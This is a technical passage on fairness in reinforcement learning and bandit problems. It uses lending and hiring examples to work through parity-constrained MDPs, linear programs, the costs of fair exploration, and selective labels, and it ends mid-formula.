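A lender that knows how loans and refusals change people's scores still has to work out the best policy. Computing a policy from a known MDP is called planning. Without a fairness constraint, planning is easy in an MDP of moderate size because the lender can choose the best action in each state separately. With a constraint that compares groups, the lender can no longer make these choices separately.

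### Why the Bellman equation stops working

The shortcut is the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

V(s) is the highest expected return from state s, and the expression in square brackets is the Q-value of action a. Once the lender knows V for the later states, it can choose the best action in s without considering anything else. In the three-level lending example, suppose everyone applies twice. On the second application, only loans to high-score applicants make money, at 0.75 each. On the first, approving a middle-score applicant has a Q-value of 0.43, as calculated earlier, and refusing has a Q-value of 0, so the lender approves regardless of who else is applying.

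Now suppose that everyone in group A starts with a high score and everyone in group B with a middle score. The lender must satisfy return parity, with each approval counting as a benefit of 1. Its most profitable policy gives members of A an average of 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.855 discounted approvals, and members of B 1 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1.702. The lender has two main ways to close the gap of 0.153:

- It can refuse about 18% of A's high-score applicants on the second application, which gives up a profit of 0.75 each time.
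- It can approve about 77% of the members of B who defaulted on their first loan and now have a low score, which loses 1.50 each time.

Refusing people in A is cheaper than approving people in B if A makes up less than two thirds of applicants, and more expensive if A makes up more. The best decision about a low-score applicant in B therefore depends on A's share of applicants. It also depends on A's starting scores, because if everyone in A had started in the middle too, there would be no gap and the lender would refuse every low-score applicant. The Bellman equation for a low-score applicant in B includes neither A's share nor A's starting scores.

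The lender can make the equation usable again by adding a penalty for the gap to the reward, much as Agarwal and colleagues do for classifiers. If A makes up 80% of applicants, the right penalty raises the reward for each approval in B by 1.50 and lowers it for each approval in A by 0.375. With these rewards the lender can again treat each state separately, but it has to consider both groups at once to find the right penalty. A loan to a low-score applicant in B is also now worth exactly −1.50 + 1.50 = 0, the same as a refusal, so the lender can't tell from the equation that 77% of these applicants should get a loan.

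### The linear program

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, the published version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, solve for the whole policy at once. Their unknowns are the entries d(s, a) of the occupancy measure, not the policy's probabilities. With three score levels, two groups and two actions, there are twelve of them, none of which may be negative. The lender maximises

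Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

On its own, this would put all the weight on approving high-score applicants, even if hardly anyone has a high score. The flow constraints prevent that by making the time spent in each state s′ match the ways of getting there:

Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) D(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

Here D(s′) is the share of people who start in s′. For members of group B with a high score, at γ = 0.9, the constraint is

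d(high, approve) + d(high, refuse) = 0.1 × D(high) + 0.9 × [0.78 d(middle, approve) + 0.95 d(high, approve) + d(high, refuse)]

People in B have a high score if they started with one, if they have just repaid a loan at the middle or high level, or if the lender has just refused them at the high level.

The parity constraint adds up benefit b within each group and divides by the group's share p of the population:

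|(1/p_A) Σ d(s, a) b(s, a) over A's states − (1/p_B) Σ d(s, a) b(s, a) over B's states| ≤ ε

The fairness constraint amounts to two linear inequalities, one for each direction of the gap. Because occupancies sum to 1, ε limits the gap in average benefit per step. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the groups' discounted total benefits can differ by up to 1.

The objective and all the constraints are linear, so the lender can find the optimum in polynomial time. It then recovers the policy by dividing:

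π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′), summed over all actions a′

If approving in some state has an occupancy of 0.03 and refusing has 0.01, the lender approves 75% of applicants in that state. Wen and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best fair policy whenever a fair policy exists. They show that the solutions of the constraints are exactly the occupancy measures of the fair policies.

The objective and flow constraints come from earlier work on constrained MDPs, in which a decision-maker maximises its return while keeping other expected totals, such as fuel use, within set limits. Wen and colleagues add a way to write parity as such a limit. Their formulation assumes that nobody changes group, because the constraint compares people by the group they started in, while the occupancy measure records their current state. Their version of equal opportunity compares people who were qualified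 at the start, so the state must also record whether each person was initially qualified.

The program can give applicants with the same score different chances of approval in different groups. If the law forbids this, the lender has to add a condition for each score:

d(A, approve) / d(A, either action) = d(B, approve) / d(B, either action)

Multiplying out gives products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. The problem also becomes nonlinear when the lender can't see part of the state. In Deng and colleagues' model, the lender can't see who is qualified, so it has to treat qualified and unqualified people with the same score alike, which leads to the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier. Hidden information would cause this difficulty even without a fairness constraint.

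### The average of two fair policies

The set of fair occupancy measures is convex (the average of any two members is also in the set), but the set of fair policies is not when a policy is written as a list of probabilities. Suppose people care only about getting a second loan, which is available only to those who got a first, and 25% of group A get one. The table shows four policies for group B.

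| Policy for group B | Approved for the first loan | Approved for the second, among those who apply | Share of the group with a second loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous first, strict later | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Strict first, generous later | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Average of the two policies' probabilities | 62.5% | 62.5% | 39% |
| Average of their occupancy measures | 62.5% | 40% | 25% |

Averaging the approval probabilities of two fair policies gives an unfair one, because the share of the group that gets a second loan is a product of two probabilities. Averaging the policies' occupancy measures instead keeps that share at 25%. On average, 62.5% of the group apply for a second loan and 25% get one, so the resulting policy must approve 25/62.5 = 40% of second-loan applicants.

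Methods that improve a policy through small changes to its probabilities or other parameters can therefore get stuck at a policy that is better than every nearby fair policy but worse than one further away. The linear program doesn't have this problem.

### When there are too many states to list

The linear program needs an unknown for every pair of state and action. An applicant with twenty yes-or-no features can be in about a million states, and a feature like income can take any value in a range. Joint decisions make the number of states grow even faster. If a bank chooses a portfolio of loans at once and each applicant can be in one of six states, ten applicants have about 60 million joint states. Wen and colleagues extend the parity constraint to such batches, but they consider this growth inevitable if each decision may depend on everyone's state.

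For large problems they describe the policy with a limited number of parameters and search by simulation. The algorithm repeats these steps:

- It draws a sample of policies from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters.
- It simulates each policy several times to estimate the bank's return and the gap between the groups.
- If enough policies have gaps safely below the tolerance, it keeps those with the highest returns. Otherwise it keeps those with the smallest gaps.
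- It moves the distribution towards the policies it kept.

The search returns a policy only if the estimated gap is small enough. Wen and colleagues prove that a returned policy is fair with high probability if the simulations are long and numerous enough. The number of simulations needed grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε quadruples it. Unlike the linear program, the search doesn't guarantee the best fair policy, and it can return no policy even when a fair one exists.

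### Lotteries, and problems with no fair policy

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Wen and colleagues prove that under a parity constraint the best policy may have to randomise. In their example, members of the majority get an average benefit of 0.5 per step whatever the policy. For members of the minority, the first action determines whether they stay permanently in a bad state, with an average benefit of 0, or a good one, with an average of 1. Either fixed choice leaves a gap of 0.5 between the groups. Tossing a coin for each person closes the gap because the minority's average is then also 0.5, although half its members get 1 and the other half get 0.

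The same theorem also shows that a fair policy may not exist. If the good state in the example gives no benefit either, the minority gets nothing under any policy, and no policy can bring the gap below 0.5.

With a single parity constraint, the lender needs a lottery in at most one state. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one with no more nonzero unknowns than binding constraints. There is one flow constraint for each state, and every state that people reach needs at least one nonzero unknown. The parity constraint allows one more, so at most one state has two and requires a lottery. In the example with two applications, if A makes up 80% of applicants, only low-score members of B applying for the second time face a lottery.

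Fair classifiers sometimes randomise too. Hardt and colleagues choose randomly between two thresholds to achieve equalized odds, and Agarwal and colleagues choose randomly among classifiers. A bigger difference from supervised learning is that a fair policy may not exist. A classifier can always satisfy demographic parity by approving everyone, however unprofitable that is. Approving everyone also guarantees parity for a lender making repeated decisions if benefit means approval, but not if it means income, health or a credit score. Parity in those outcomes could also be impossible for a single decision, but the standard static definitions compare decisions, while interest in sequential fairness comes largely from how decisions affect people afterwards.

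### Four ways to run a simulated bank

Wen and colleagues tested their simulation-based search on a model of a bank, using credit data from Hardt and colleagues. They treated White applicants as the majority group and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority group. The bank estimated an applicant's chance of repaying as α/(α + β). A repayment added 1 to α, a default added 1 to β, and a refusal added a fixed amount τ to β. With α = 8, β = 2 and an invented τ of 0.5, a refusal would lower the estimate from 80% to 76%. The bank also started with less information about minority applicants, so a risk-averse bank might refuse them more often even if they were equally likely to repay.

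They compared four methods:

- The race-blind bank maximised its own reward without a fairness constraint.
- The bank that ignored dynamics equalised approval rates on the starting population and assumed that this population would never change, as in supervised learning.
- The bank that modelled dynamics used the search described above, with a tolerance of 0.1.
- The bank that assumed the worst about dynamics required parity however the applicants might be distributed across states. In this model, that meant giving everyone the same chance of a loan whatever their record.

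| Method | Bank's reward | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Ignoring dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Modelling dynamics | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Assuming the worst about dynamics | 10.00 | 0 |

The bank that modelled dynamics gave up about 0.3% of its reward for fairness, and the bank that assumed the worst case gave up about 4%. Wen and colleagues take the results as evidence that dynamics matter, and the bank that ignored them did miss its target. But that bank still cut the gap from 0.42 to 0.14, and modelling dynamics cut it by only another 0.04. Modelling dynamics made even less difference when the constraint was equal opportunity. The gap was then 0.37 for the race-blind bank, 0.11 for the bank that ignored dynamics and 0.10 for the one that modelled them.

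These differences depend on values Wen and colleagues chose by hand, including the harm done by a refusal, the bank's risk aversion, and how much the bank knew about each group at the start. They note that estimating the dynamics would take data that follow applicants over time. The simulation therefore shows that a static constraint can miss its target, but it doesn't show how large the miss would be in actual lending.

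### Many overlapping groups

With two groups, parity adds only two inequalities to the linear program. The number grows quickly if the lender also has to protect combinations of groups. Suppose the population divides equally into men and women of groups A and B, and the lender approves all the men in A, all the women in B and nobody else. Men and women have the same approval rate, and so do groups A and B, but women in A and men in B are all rejected. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are over a million such combinations.

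*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms for this problem. In its model, a group is a set of states, such as the neighbourhoods with a certain population in a region that needs disaster relief. The benefit from each step goes to every group that includes the current state.

One approach guarantees each group a minimum total benefit instead of requiring parity. The argument for this is that making the worst-off group's total as high as possible leaves every group at least as well off as it would be under any policy with equal totals. If an equal policy gives every group 5, the policy that is best for the worst-off group gives that group at least 5, so every group gets at least 5. It may also give another group 50, and someone who cares about the gap itself would object to that. Because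 the minimum applies to a group's total, a very small group is guaranteed as much as a large one unless the designer sets separate minimums.

The method is a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. In each round the regulator puts extra weight on a group that has fallen short of its minimum. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which benefits to that group count for more, so the Bellman equation applies again. The final result is a lottery over the policies from all the rounds. The regulator doesn't go through the groups one by one. It uses a subroutine, called an oracle, which Eaton and colleagues assume can find the worst-off group efficiently. They prove three results:

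| Setting | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Few enough states to list | None | A nearly optimal solution in time polynomial in the number of states and the logarithm of the number of groups |
| Large state space, structured groups | A solver for ordinary reinforcement learning problems, and a small set of states in which any two groups differ | A nearly optimal solution in time polynomial in the size of that set and the logarithm of the number of groups |
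| Large state space, any groups | A solver for ordinary reinforcement learning problems | Convergence in the limit, which can be exponentially slow in the worst case |

The logarithm makes a million groups manageable, since the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14. Groups defined by combinations of d yes-or-no attributes have the structure that the second result requires, with a set of d states.

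In all three cases the minimums hold on average over the lottery, so the single policy someone faces may treat a group badly. Eaton and colleagues propose penalising each policy's shortfalls without crediting its surpluses, so that one policy can't make up for another.

Their experiment used the algorithm from the third result, which has the weakest guarantee but is the simplest. A program moved around a small network whose nodes were divided into three groups by their number of connections. Each step earned a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the group, and the best policy without a constraint was to go to a well-connected node and stay there. With a required minimum of 0.04 per step for each group, the algorithm met all three minimums after a few rounds. Meeting them reduces the average reward from 0.30 to at most 0.20, because the program must spend at least 40% of its time in the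 group that earns 0.1 and at least 20% in the group that earns 0.2. The three groups didn't overlap, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works with many intersecting groups.

### Several tasks at once

A policy can also be fair on one task and unfair on another. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a recommender system that should attract clicks and also keep users interested over the long run. If it gives two groups equal click rates but serves one group's long-term interests badly, that group may leave the platform. They therefore require the gap in returns between every two groups to stay within ε on every task. With five groups and two tasks, there are 20 gaps to control.

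Song and colleagues' algorithm for small state spaces doesn't know the dynamics in advance, which is a problem of learning more than of planning. It therefore compares a high estimate of one group's return with a low estimate of the other's, and accepts a policy only if even that gap is within the tolerance. They prove that, with high probability, no episode violates the constraint on any task, and that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

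The proof assumes that the algorithm starts with a policy that is fair on every task, with a known gap strictly below ε. Such a policy may be hard to find, and the examples by Wen and colleagues show that one may not exist even for a single task. The bound on lost reward also gets worse as the starting policy's gap approaches ε.

Song and colleagues tested this algorithm on a chain of seven states in which a simulated swimmer tries to move right. The two groups had different dynamics. One task rewarded reaching the far end, and the other rewarded passing the third state. An earlier algorithm that enforced fairness only on the first task did about as well on that task but significantly violated the constraint on the second, even though the tasks were very similar.

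One method for large state spaces updates one group's policy at a time while holding the other groups' returns fixed. Each update solves a constrained MDP in which the group's return must stay within ε of the others' returns. Updating the groups separately can miss the best solution. If ε is zero, for example, neither of two groups can improve its return alone, even if both could improve together.

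The tests of this version used simulated robots that had to run forwards and backwards. The groups were robots with different bodies or physical conditions, such as a standard model and one with feet twice as large. The comparison method enforced fairness on one task at a time and alternated between the two. Across six pairs of robots, the new method reduced the larger of the two tasks' gaps by 17% to 58%. For the standard robot and the one with larger feet, that gap fell from 392 to 166. The guarantee against violations covers only the version for small state spaces.

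## The cost of being fair while still learning

A lender can use the linear program only if it knows how often people repay at each score and how their scores change afterward. If it doesn't, it has to learn by lending, because a refusal never shows whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this exploration, which means taking an action partly to find out what it leads to. In the three-level lending example, a lender that has never approved a middle-score applicant doesn't know that such loans pay off over two applications. It has to approve some of these applicants, wait to see who repays, and then see how those who repaid do once they have high scores.

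A classifier trained offline learns from stored records, so nobody loses a loan if it rejects everyone in one group on its first pass over the data. An auditor can also check the finished model before it is used on applicants. A lending system that learns by exploring makes its early mistakes on real applicants. Its policy doesn't yet reflect who is a good risk, so it can't reliably be fair either. The designer has to decide whether the fairness condition protects these early applicants too.

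Researchers usually measure how much reward a learner loses while learning by its regret, the difference between the total reward it earns and what it would have earned by following the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round tends to zero.

### Favouring only the better action

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, protect people from the first round on. Their condition, meritocratic fairness, applies to every state s and every two actions a and a′:

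if Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a′), then P(a | s, history) ≥ P(a′ | s, history)

The algorithm must satisfy this condition with high probability in every round, whatever MDP it faces. The condition requires it to choose two equally good actions with equal probability. In Jabbari and colleagues' hiring example, an action might be to recruit from a particular pool of applicants, and the firm may favour one pool over another only if doing so is better for the firm in the long run. The condition compares actions instead of groups, and the Q-values measure the firm's reward, not the applicants' benefit.

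An earlier version, in *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), measured an action's quality by its expected immediate reward. That works when decisions have no lasting effect, but it would give the wrong result in the lending example. Approving a middle-score applicant has an immediate reward of −0.10 and refusing has 0, so the lender could never approve such applicants more than half the time. Yet approval is better for the lender over two applications, with a Q-value of 0.43 against 0 for refusal, and it gives the applicant a loan. Measuring quality by Q-values allows the lender to approve all of these applicants.

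Jabbari and colleagues also define two weaker conditions, each with a tolerance α:

- Approximate-choice fairness lets the probability of a worse action exceed that of a better one by at most α. With α = 0.1, the lender could refuse the middle-score applicant 55% of the time.
- Approximate-action fairness forbids favouring an action only if its Q-value is more than α below the other's. With α = 0.1, the lender still couldn't refuse this applicant more often than it approves. With α = 0.5, it could refuse every time.

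### Twenty states in a row

Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of n states to show how much the exact condition can slow learning. Going right moves the learner to the next state, or keeps it in place if it is already in the last one. Going left sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 per step except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. A firm might face something similar if the benefits of a new recruiting pool appeared only after many consecutive seasons of using it, and every return to the old pool undid the progress.

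If the last state gives a reward of 1, right is better than left in every state. If it gives 0.5, the two actions are equally good everywhere, and a fair algorithm must always choose each with probability one half. The algorithm's observations are the same in both cases until it reaches the last state. Until then, it must choose left and right with equal probability at every step, because favouring right would be unfair if the reward turned out to be 0.5.

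With 20 states, the fair algorithm needs to go right 19 times in a row. The average number of fair coin tosses needed for a run of m heads is 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 2, so it takes 1,048,574 steps on average to reach the end. An algorithm that always goes right gets there in 19. Each additional state adds one step for that algorithm and roughly doubles the fair algorithm's average.

Without a fairness constraint, standard algorithms find a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues prove that fair algorithms can need far more. For k actions per state and small enough tolerances, the number of steps is at least of this order:

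| Condition | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Exact fairness | kⁿ |
| Approximate-choice fairness | (k/(1 + kα))ⁿ |
| Approximate-action fairness | k^(c/(1 − γ)), for a constant c between ½ and 1 that is smaller than γ |

Tolerance in the probabilities doesn't help much. With α = 0.1, the algorithm can go right 55% of the time, which cuts the average wait in the 20-state chain to about 190,000 steps. The wait still grows exponentially with the number of states.

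Tolerance in the Q-values removes the exponential dependence on the number of states because discounting makes distant states unimportant. Events beyond a certain distance, roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), can't change a Q-value by more than α. Within that distance, an unexplored path might still be much better or worse than a familiar one, so the algorithm has to search without favouring either. With two actions and c just below γ, the bound is about 2¹⁹ steps (half a million) at γ = 0.95 and about 2⁹⁹ (6 × 10²⁹) at γ = 0.99.

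### An algorithm that explores fairly

Many learning algorithms explore through optimism. They treat an action with little data as if it were as good as it could plausibly be, and so they favour it. This can violate even approximate-action fairness, because the action may be much worse than the others.

Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-E3, relies on two facts instead. Choosing among all actions with equal probability never violates the condition, and neither does a policy that uses only actions within α of the best one in each state. The algorithm works as follows:

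- In an unfamiliar state, it acts completely at random for a number of steps that depends on the discount factor. After enough of these random walks from the same state, it can estimate the state's rewards, transitions and Q-values, and it marks the state as known.
- In a known state, it discards every action whose estimated Q-value is too far below the best.
- Using only the remaining actions, it looks for a policy that soon reaches an unknown state. If it finds one with a high enough chance of success, it follows that policy. Otherwise it follows the policy that earns the most within the known states.

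Jabbari and colleagues prove that if the known states don't already allow a nearly optimal return, a fair policy can leave them quickly with a reasonable probability.

The bound on Fair-E3's learning time grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 32. In the chain, going from 20 to 40 states multiplies the wait under exact fairness by about a million. But the bound also grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). Their lower bound shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable, and they didn't try to make the rest of the bound small. For 20 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1, the formula gives about 10²⁹ steps, even leaving out its constants and a factor for how quickly the best policy reaches its long-run behavior. The theorem shows how the time needed for fair learning grows, but it doesn't make fair learning practical.

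When the lender has to discover the effects of its loans, a higher γ makes fair learning slower, because each Q-value depends on more of the future. In Jabbari and Wang's results, by contrast, a long horizon meant giving up less to be fair.

### When actions have no lasting effect

A learner that must be fair gives up some reward even when today's decision doesn't affect tomorrow's choices. Joseph and colleagues studied this case, known as a bandit problem. In each round, the learner picks one of k options, called arms, and sees a random reward from that arm only. The arms might be categories of loan applicants, each with an unknown average profit.

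Their algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each arm's average reward. Suppose the intervals are 0.70–0.80 for A, 0.62–0.72 for B and 0.55–0.65 for C. The intervals for A and B overlap, so the two arms may be equally good and need equal probabilities of being chosen. The same goes for B and C. All three arms therefore get the same probability, even though A is clearly better than C. The algorithm can drop an arm only when a gap between the intervals separates it from the leaders.

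FairBandits needs on the order of k³ rounds before its average regret starts to become small, while ordinary algorithms need on the order of k. With ten arms, that is 1,000 rounds against 10, ignoring constants. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can improve on k³ in the worst case. They construct arms whose average rewards are about 1/(3k) apart, with some neighbours exactly equal. Telling such neighbours apart takes on the order of k² observations of an arm, and a fair algorithm must play all k arms equally often until then, so the total is on the order of k³ rounds.

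In a bandit problem, playing every arm equally often at least provides information about every arm, but on the chain, choosing actions equally often almost never reaches the one state that would allow the algorithm to favor some actions over others. Because actions have lasting effects, the learning time grows exponentially rather than cubically.

Fair learning can also take exponentially many rounds when decisions have no lasting effects, if the learner sees features of each applicant. Joseph and colleagues link this problem to the "Knows What It Knows" model, in which a learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". A fair lender can favour one applicant over another only when it is sure of their ranking, so it learns quickly only if a learner in that model would rarely have to answer "I don't know". If expected repayment is a linear function of the features, the number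 of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of features. The number of rounds can be exponential if people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default.

More recent bandit results show that some fairness conditions hinder learning much more than others. The figures below leave out constants and logarithmic factors where the theorems do.

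- *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) finds a mild cost for a class of linear problems. Regret over T rounds is of order log² T with fairness, while without it the known lower bound is log T. For a million rounds, the extra factor is about 14. It comes from cases where the data don't yet show which of two arms is better.
- *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Regret then has an ordinary part of order √T and a part due to fairness. With d features, the fairness part is of order T^((d − 2)/(d − 1)) for d ≥ 4. Over a million rounds, the ordinary part is about 1,000, but the fairness part is about 10,000 with four features and 250,000 with eleven.
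- *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* (2025) considers a learner that hands out items without knowing how much people value them. Guaranteeing everyone a proportional share in expectation at every step costs regret of order √T. Ensuring that nobody prefers another person's share costs T^(2/3).

### What the exact condition protects

Jabbari and colleagues give two reasons for requiring fairness in every round. Learning may take a long time or never end, so exempting the learning phase could leave many people badly treated. And an algorithm allowed to break the rule in, say, 1% of its decisions could treat every member of a group unfairly if that group made up 1% of the population.

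Even so, the condition allows some discrimination, because it forbids favouring a worse action but doesn't require favouring a better one. A firm could hire from group A whenever A's candidate is better and toss a coin whenever B's is. If each group has the better candidate half the time, A gets 75% of the jobs. Jabbari and colleagues call this "conditional discrimination" and regard their condition as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. Fair-E3's guarantee therefore doesn't protect applicants from this kind of discrimination. The lower bounds show that even this modest requirement can make learning exponentially slow.

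The exact fairness condition reduces reward only while the decision-maker is still learning the Q-values. Once it knows them, it can satisfy the condition with an optimal policy that chooses equally among the best actions in each state and never takes the others. By contrast, the best policy that satisfies a parity constraint often earns less than the best policy without one, however much the lender knows.

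The lower bounds also describe a worst case, in which one wrong move undoes all progress. A wrong move does much less damage in the three-level lending example. An applicant who starts with a low score reaches the high score after about four applications on average if the lender always approves, and after about eight if it approves or refuses at random with equal probability. Random exploration takes only about twice as long, although the lender would still need many applicants to estimate the Q-values well enough to favour either action.

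### Keeping groups equal during learning

Parity between groups can be much easier to maintain during learning than meritocratic fairness. If both groups faced the same chain, a learner that always went right would satisfy return parity, because both groups would receive the same benefits. Return parity doesn't limit how strongly the learner favours an action.

Wen and colleagues gave an early guarantee for this kind of learning. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the regret, and Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), gave up the demand that no episode break the constraint. Over K episodes, the guarantees are as follows:

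| Work | Regret | Violations during learning | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Order K^(2/3) | None, with high probability | A policy that is fair whatever the dynamics |
| Satija and colleagues | Order √K | None, with high probability | A policy known to be fair with room to spare |
| Yin and colleagues | Order √K | Order √K in total | Dynamics that are linear in known features |

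Wen and colleagues explore with a conservative policy, such as giving everyone the same chance of a loan. The lender follows this policy for a fixed number of episodes, m, out of a total of K. It then estimates the dynamics, computes the best fair policy from the estimates, and keeps it. The loss during exploration is proportional to m. The estimates are off by about 1/√m, which adds a loss of about K/√m over the remaining episodes. The two losses balance when m is about K^(2/3), or 10,000 episodes out of a million.

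Satija and colleagues object that this method updates the policy only once and that exploring uniformly can be unfair, for instance when benefit means income instead of loans. Their own algorithm keeps updating its policy. Like Song and colleagues' method for several tasks, it accepts only policies that keep the gap between the groups' returns within the tolerance ε even under unfavourable estimates of those returns.

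At first the estimates are too uncertain to show that any new policy is fair enough, so the algorithm uses a starting policy whose gap, ε₀, is known to be smaller than ε. It keeps using this policy until the data show, with high confidence, that the policy's gap is below the midpoint between ε₀ and ε. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that having such a starting policy is a strong assumption, but a learner with no information and no safe policy might be unfair in its first episode. They say that without the assumption, one can guarantee only that violations become rarer.

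The algorithm kept constraint violations close to zero in simulated lending where a refusal could lower the scores of one group but not the other. This held whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants. A comparison method that treated its current estimates as exact had very low regret but violated the constraint many times.

Jabbari and colleagues asked whether any meaningful fairness condition allows learning in time polynomial in every parameter, including the horizon. Satija and colleagues' bound is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and groups and in episode length. Group parity therefore meets that standard, at least for a learner that starts with a policy that is fair by a reasonable margin.

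They suggest approving every loan applicant as the starting policy, which gives both groups the same number of loans. Equal treatment of this kind can still do harm, as it did to group B's scores in the worked example based on Liu and colleagues' model.

Yin and colleagues study a learner that classifies a whole population. The state is the population's current mix of features, qualifications and groups, and an action is a classifier, such as a pair of score thresholds. They argue that when the dynamics are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee unconditionally that the fairness constraint holds over a finite number of steps. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, explores optimistically and adjusts a penalty for unfairness after every episode. With high probability, both regret and total violation over K episodes grow no faster than √K. As with LoTFair, the average violation therefore tends to zero, though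 the total can keep growing.

Yin and colleagues add up the signed differences between the required level of fairness and the level in each episode, so an especially fair episode can make up for an unfair one.

In simulations that used census-type data and assumed how people respond to decisions, L-UCBFair gave up some immediate accuracy and moved both groups towards high qualification rates. The groups' rates diverged under classifiers that optimised each step separately, even with a penalty for unfairness. L-UCBFair's theoretical guarantee assumes dynamics that are linear in a fixed set of features, but the features used in the experiments came from a pretrained neural network and met this condition only approximately. Yin and colleagues add that only deployment could truly validate the approach, and that such a theorem may not persuade the people affected to accept unfair treatment while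 the algorithm learns.

### When exploration widens access

Exploration can also benefit groups that a decision-maker has little data about. Wen and colleagues point out that an equal opportunity constraint forces a risk-averse bank to make exploratory loans to minority applicants it would otherwise refuse for lack of information.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) found that an algorithm can have a similar effect without any fairness constraint. The study used application records from a Fortune 500 firm recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science, and compared the interview choices of the firm's own recruiters with those of two algorithms. The first, a supervised model, picked the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The second, an exploring algorithm, added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance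 of being hired, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both algorithms updated their training data as outcomes came in, but only the exploring one took the value of learning into account when choosing applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
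| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised model, but gave about 20 more of those interviews to Black or Hispanic applicants. It did better than the recruiters on both measures. When it couldn't see race, ethnicity or gender, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. Li and colleagues found that it also chose better candidates than a supervised model with quotas for each group.

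The hiring rates are estimates, because the algorithms didn't actually choose who was interviewed. For applicants the firm never interviewed, Li and colleagues inferred outcomes from similar applicants it did interview. This works only if recruiters weren't picking better candidates using information missing from the data. That assumption is plausible because recruiters saw largely the same résumés as the researchers, and recruiters who granted fewer interviews didn't choose better candidates. Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it depends on the firm's judgment at later stages. Among a small group of hires with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores were more closely related to success on the job than scores from a model of the recruiters' choices.

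The exploring algorithm's preference for uncertain candidates conflicts with meritocratic fairness. If two applicants might be equally good, Joseph and colleagues require the firm to give them the same chance, but this algorithm picks the one it has less data on. That increased access here because the firm seldom interviewed people from the groups with the least data, and an extra interview usually helps the applicant. In lending, the same preference would give a group with little credit history more of the new loans and more of the defaults.

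## What the learner never observes

In the hiring study, Li and colleagues had to infer outcomes for applicants whom the firm never interviewed. Anyone checking a lender for fairness has the same problem, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that appear only for people who received the favourable decision. An auditor can check demographic parity without any labels, but checking equal opportunity in the first lending example required knowing that 12 of the applicants refused in group A would have repaid.

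Supervised learning has this problem too, although its researchers usually assume that everyone's outcome is recorded. Valdrighi and colleagues cite an audit that found selection bias, which includes selective labels, in 85% of the benchmark datasets it covered. In a fixed population, a partial remedy is to use the records of more lenient decision-makers. If one loan officer approves the kind of applicant that a stricter one refuses, the first officer's records can be used to estimate how often such people repay. This is less reliable when loans change the borrowers, because the lender's earlier decisions then determine both whose labels it has and what today's applicants are like.

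### Parity among approved applicants

A lender could measure fairness only among the people it approved. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that parity among them doesn't guarantee parity in the whole population. They consider equal opportunity, qualification parity and accuracy parity. Qualification parity holds when the same share of each group would repay. Accuracy parity holds when the lender decides correctly for the same share of each group, approving people who would repay and refusing people who would default.

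Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 60 in A and 40 in B would repay. The lender approves 50 people in A, of whom 45 repay, and 10 in B, of whom 9 repay.

| | A, approved only | B, approved only | A, everyone | B, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 90% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% | 80% | 68% |
| Repayers approved | 100% | 100% | 75% | 22.5% |

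Equal opportunity, in the last row, is the worst case. Among approved applicants, the approval rate of repayers is 100% by definition, so the measured gap between groups is always zero. Under the other two definitions, an algorithm can close the gap among approved applicants by changing whom it approves, while the groups as a whole stay just as unequal.

### Filling in the missing labels

The lender can instead train a predictor on its past borrowers and use the predictions as labels for the people it refuses. For each group, let r be the share of applicants refused and ε the average error among them, meaning the predicted label minus the true one. A positive ε means that the predictor overestimates how many of them would repay. For qualification parity, with both gaps measured as B minus A, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

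apparent gap = true gap + (r_B ε_B − r_A ε_A)

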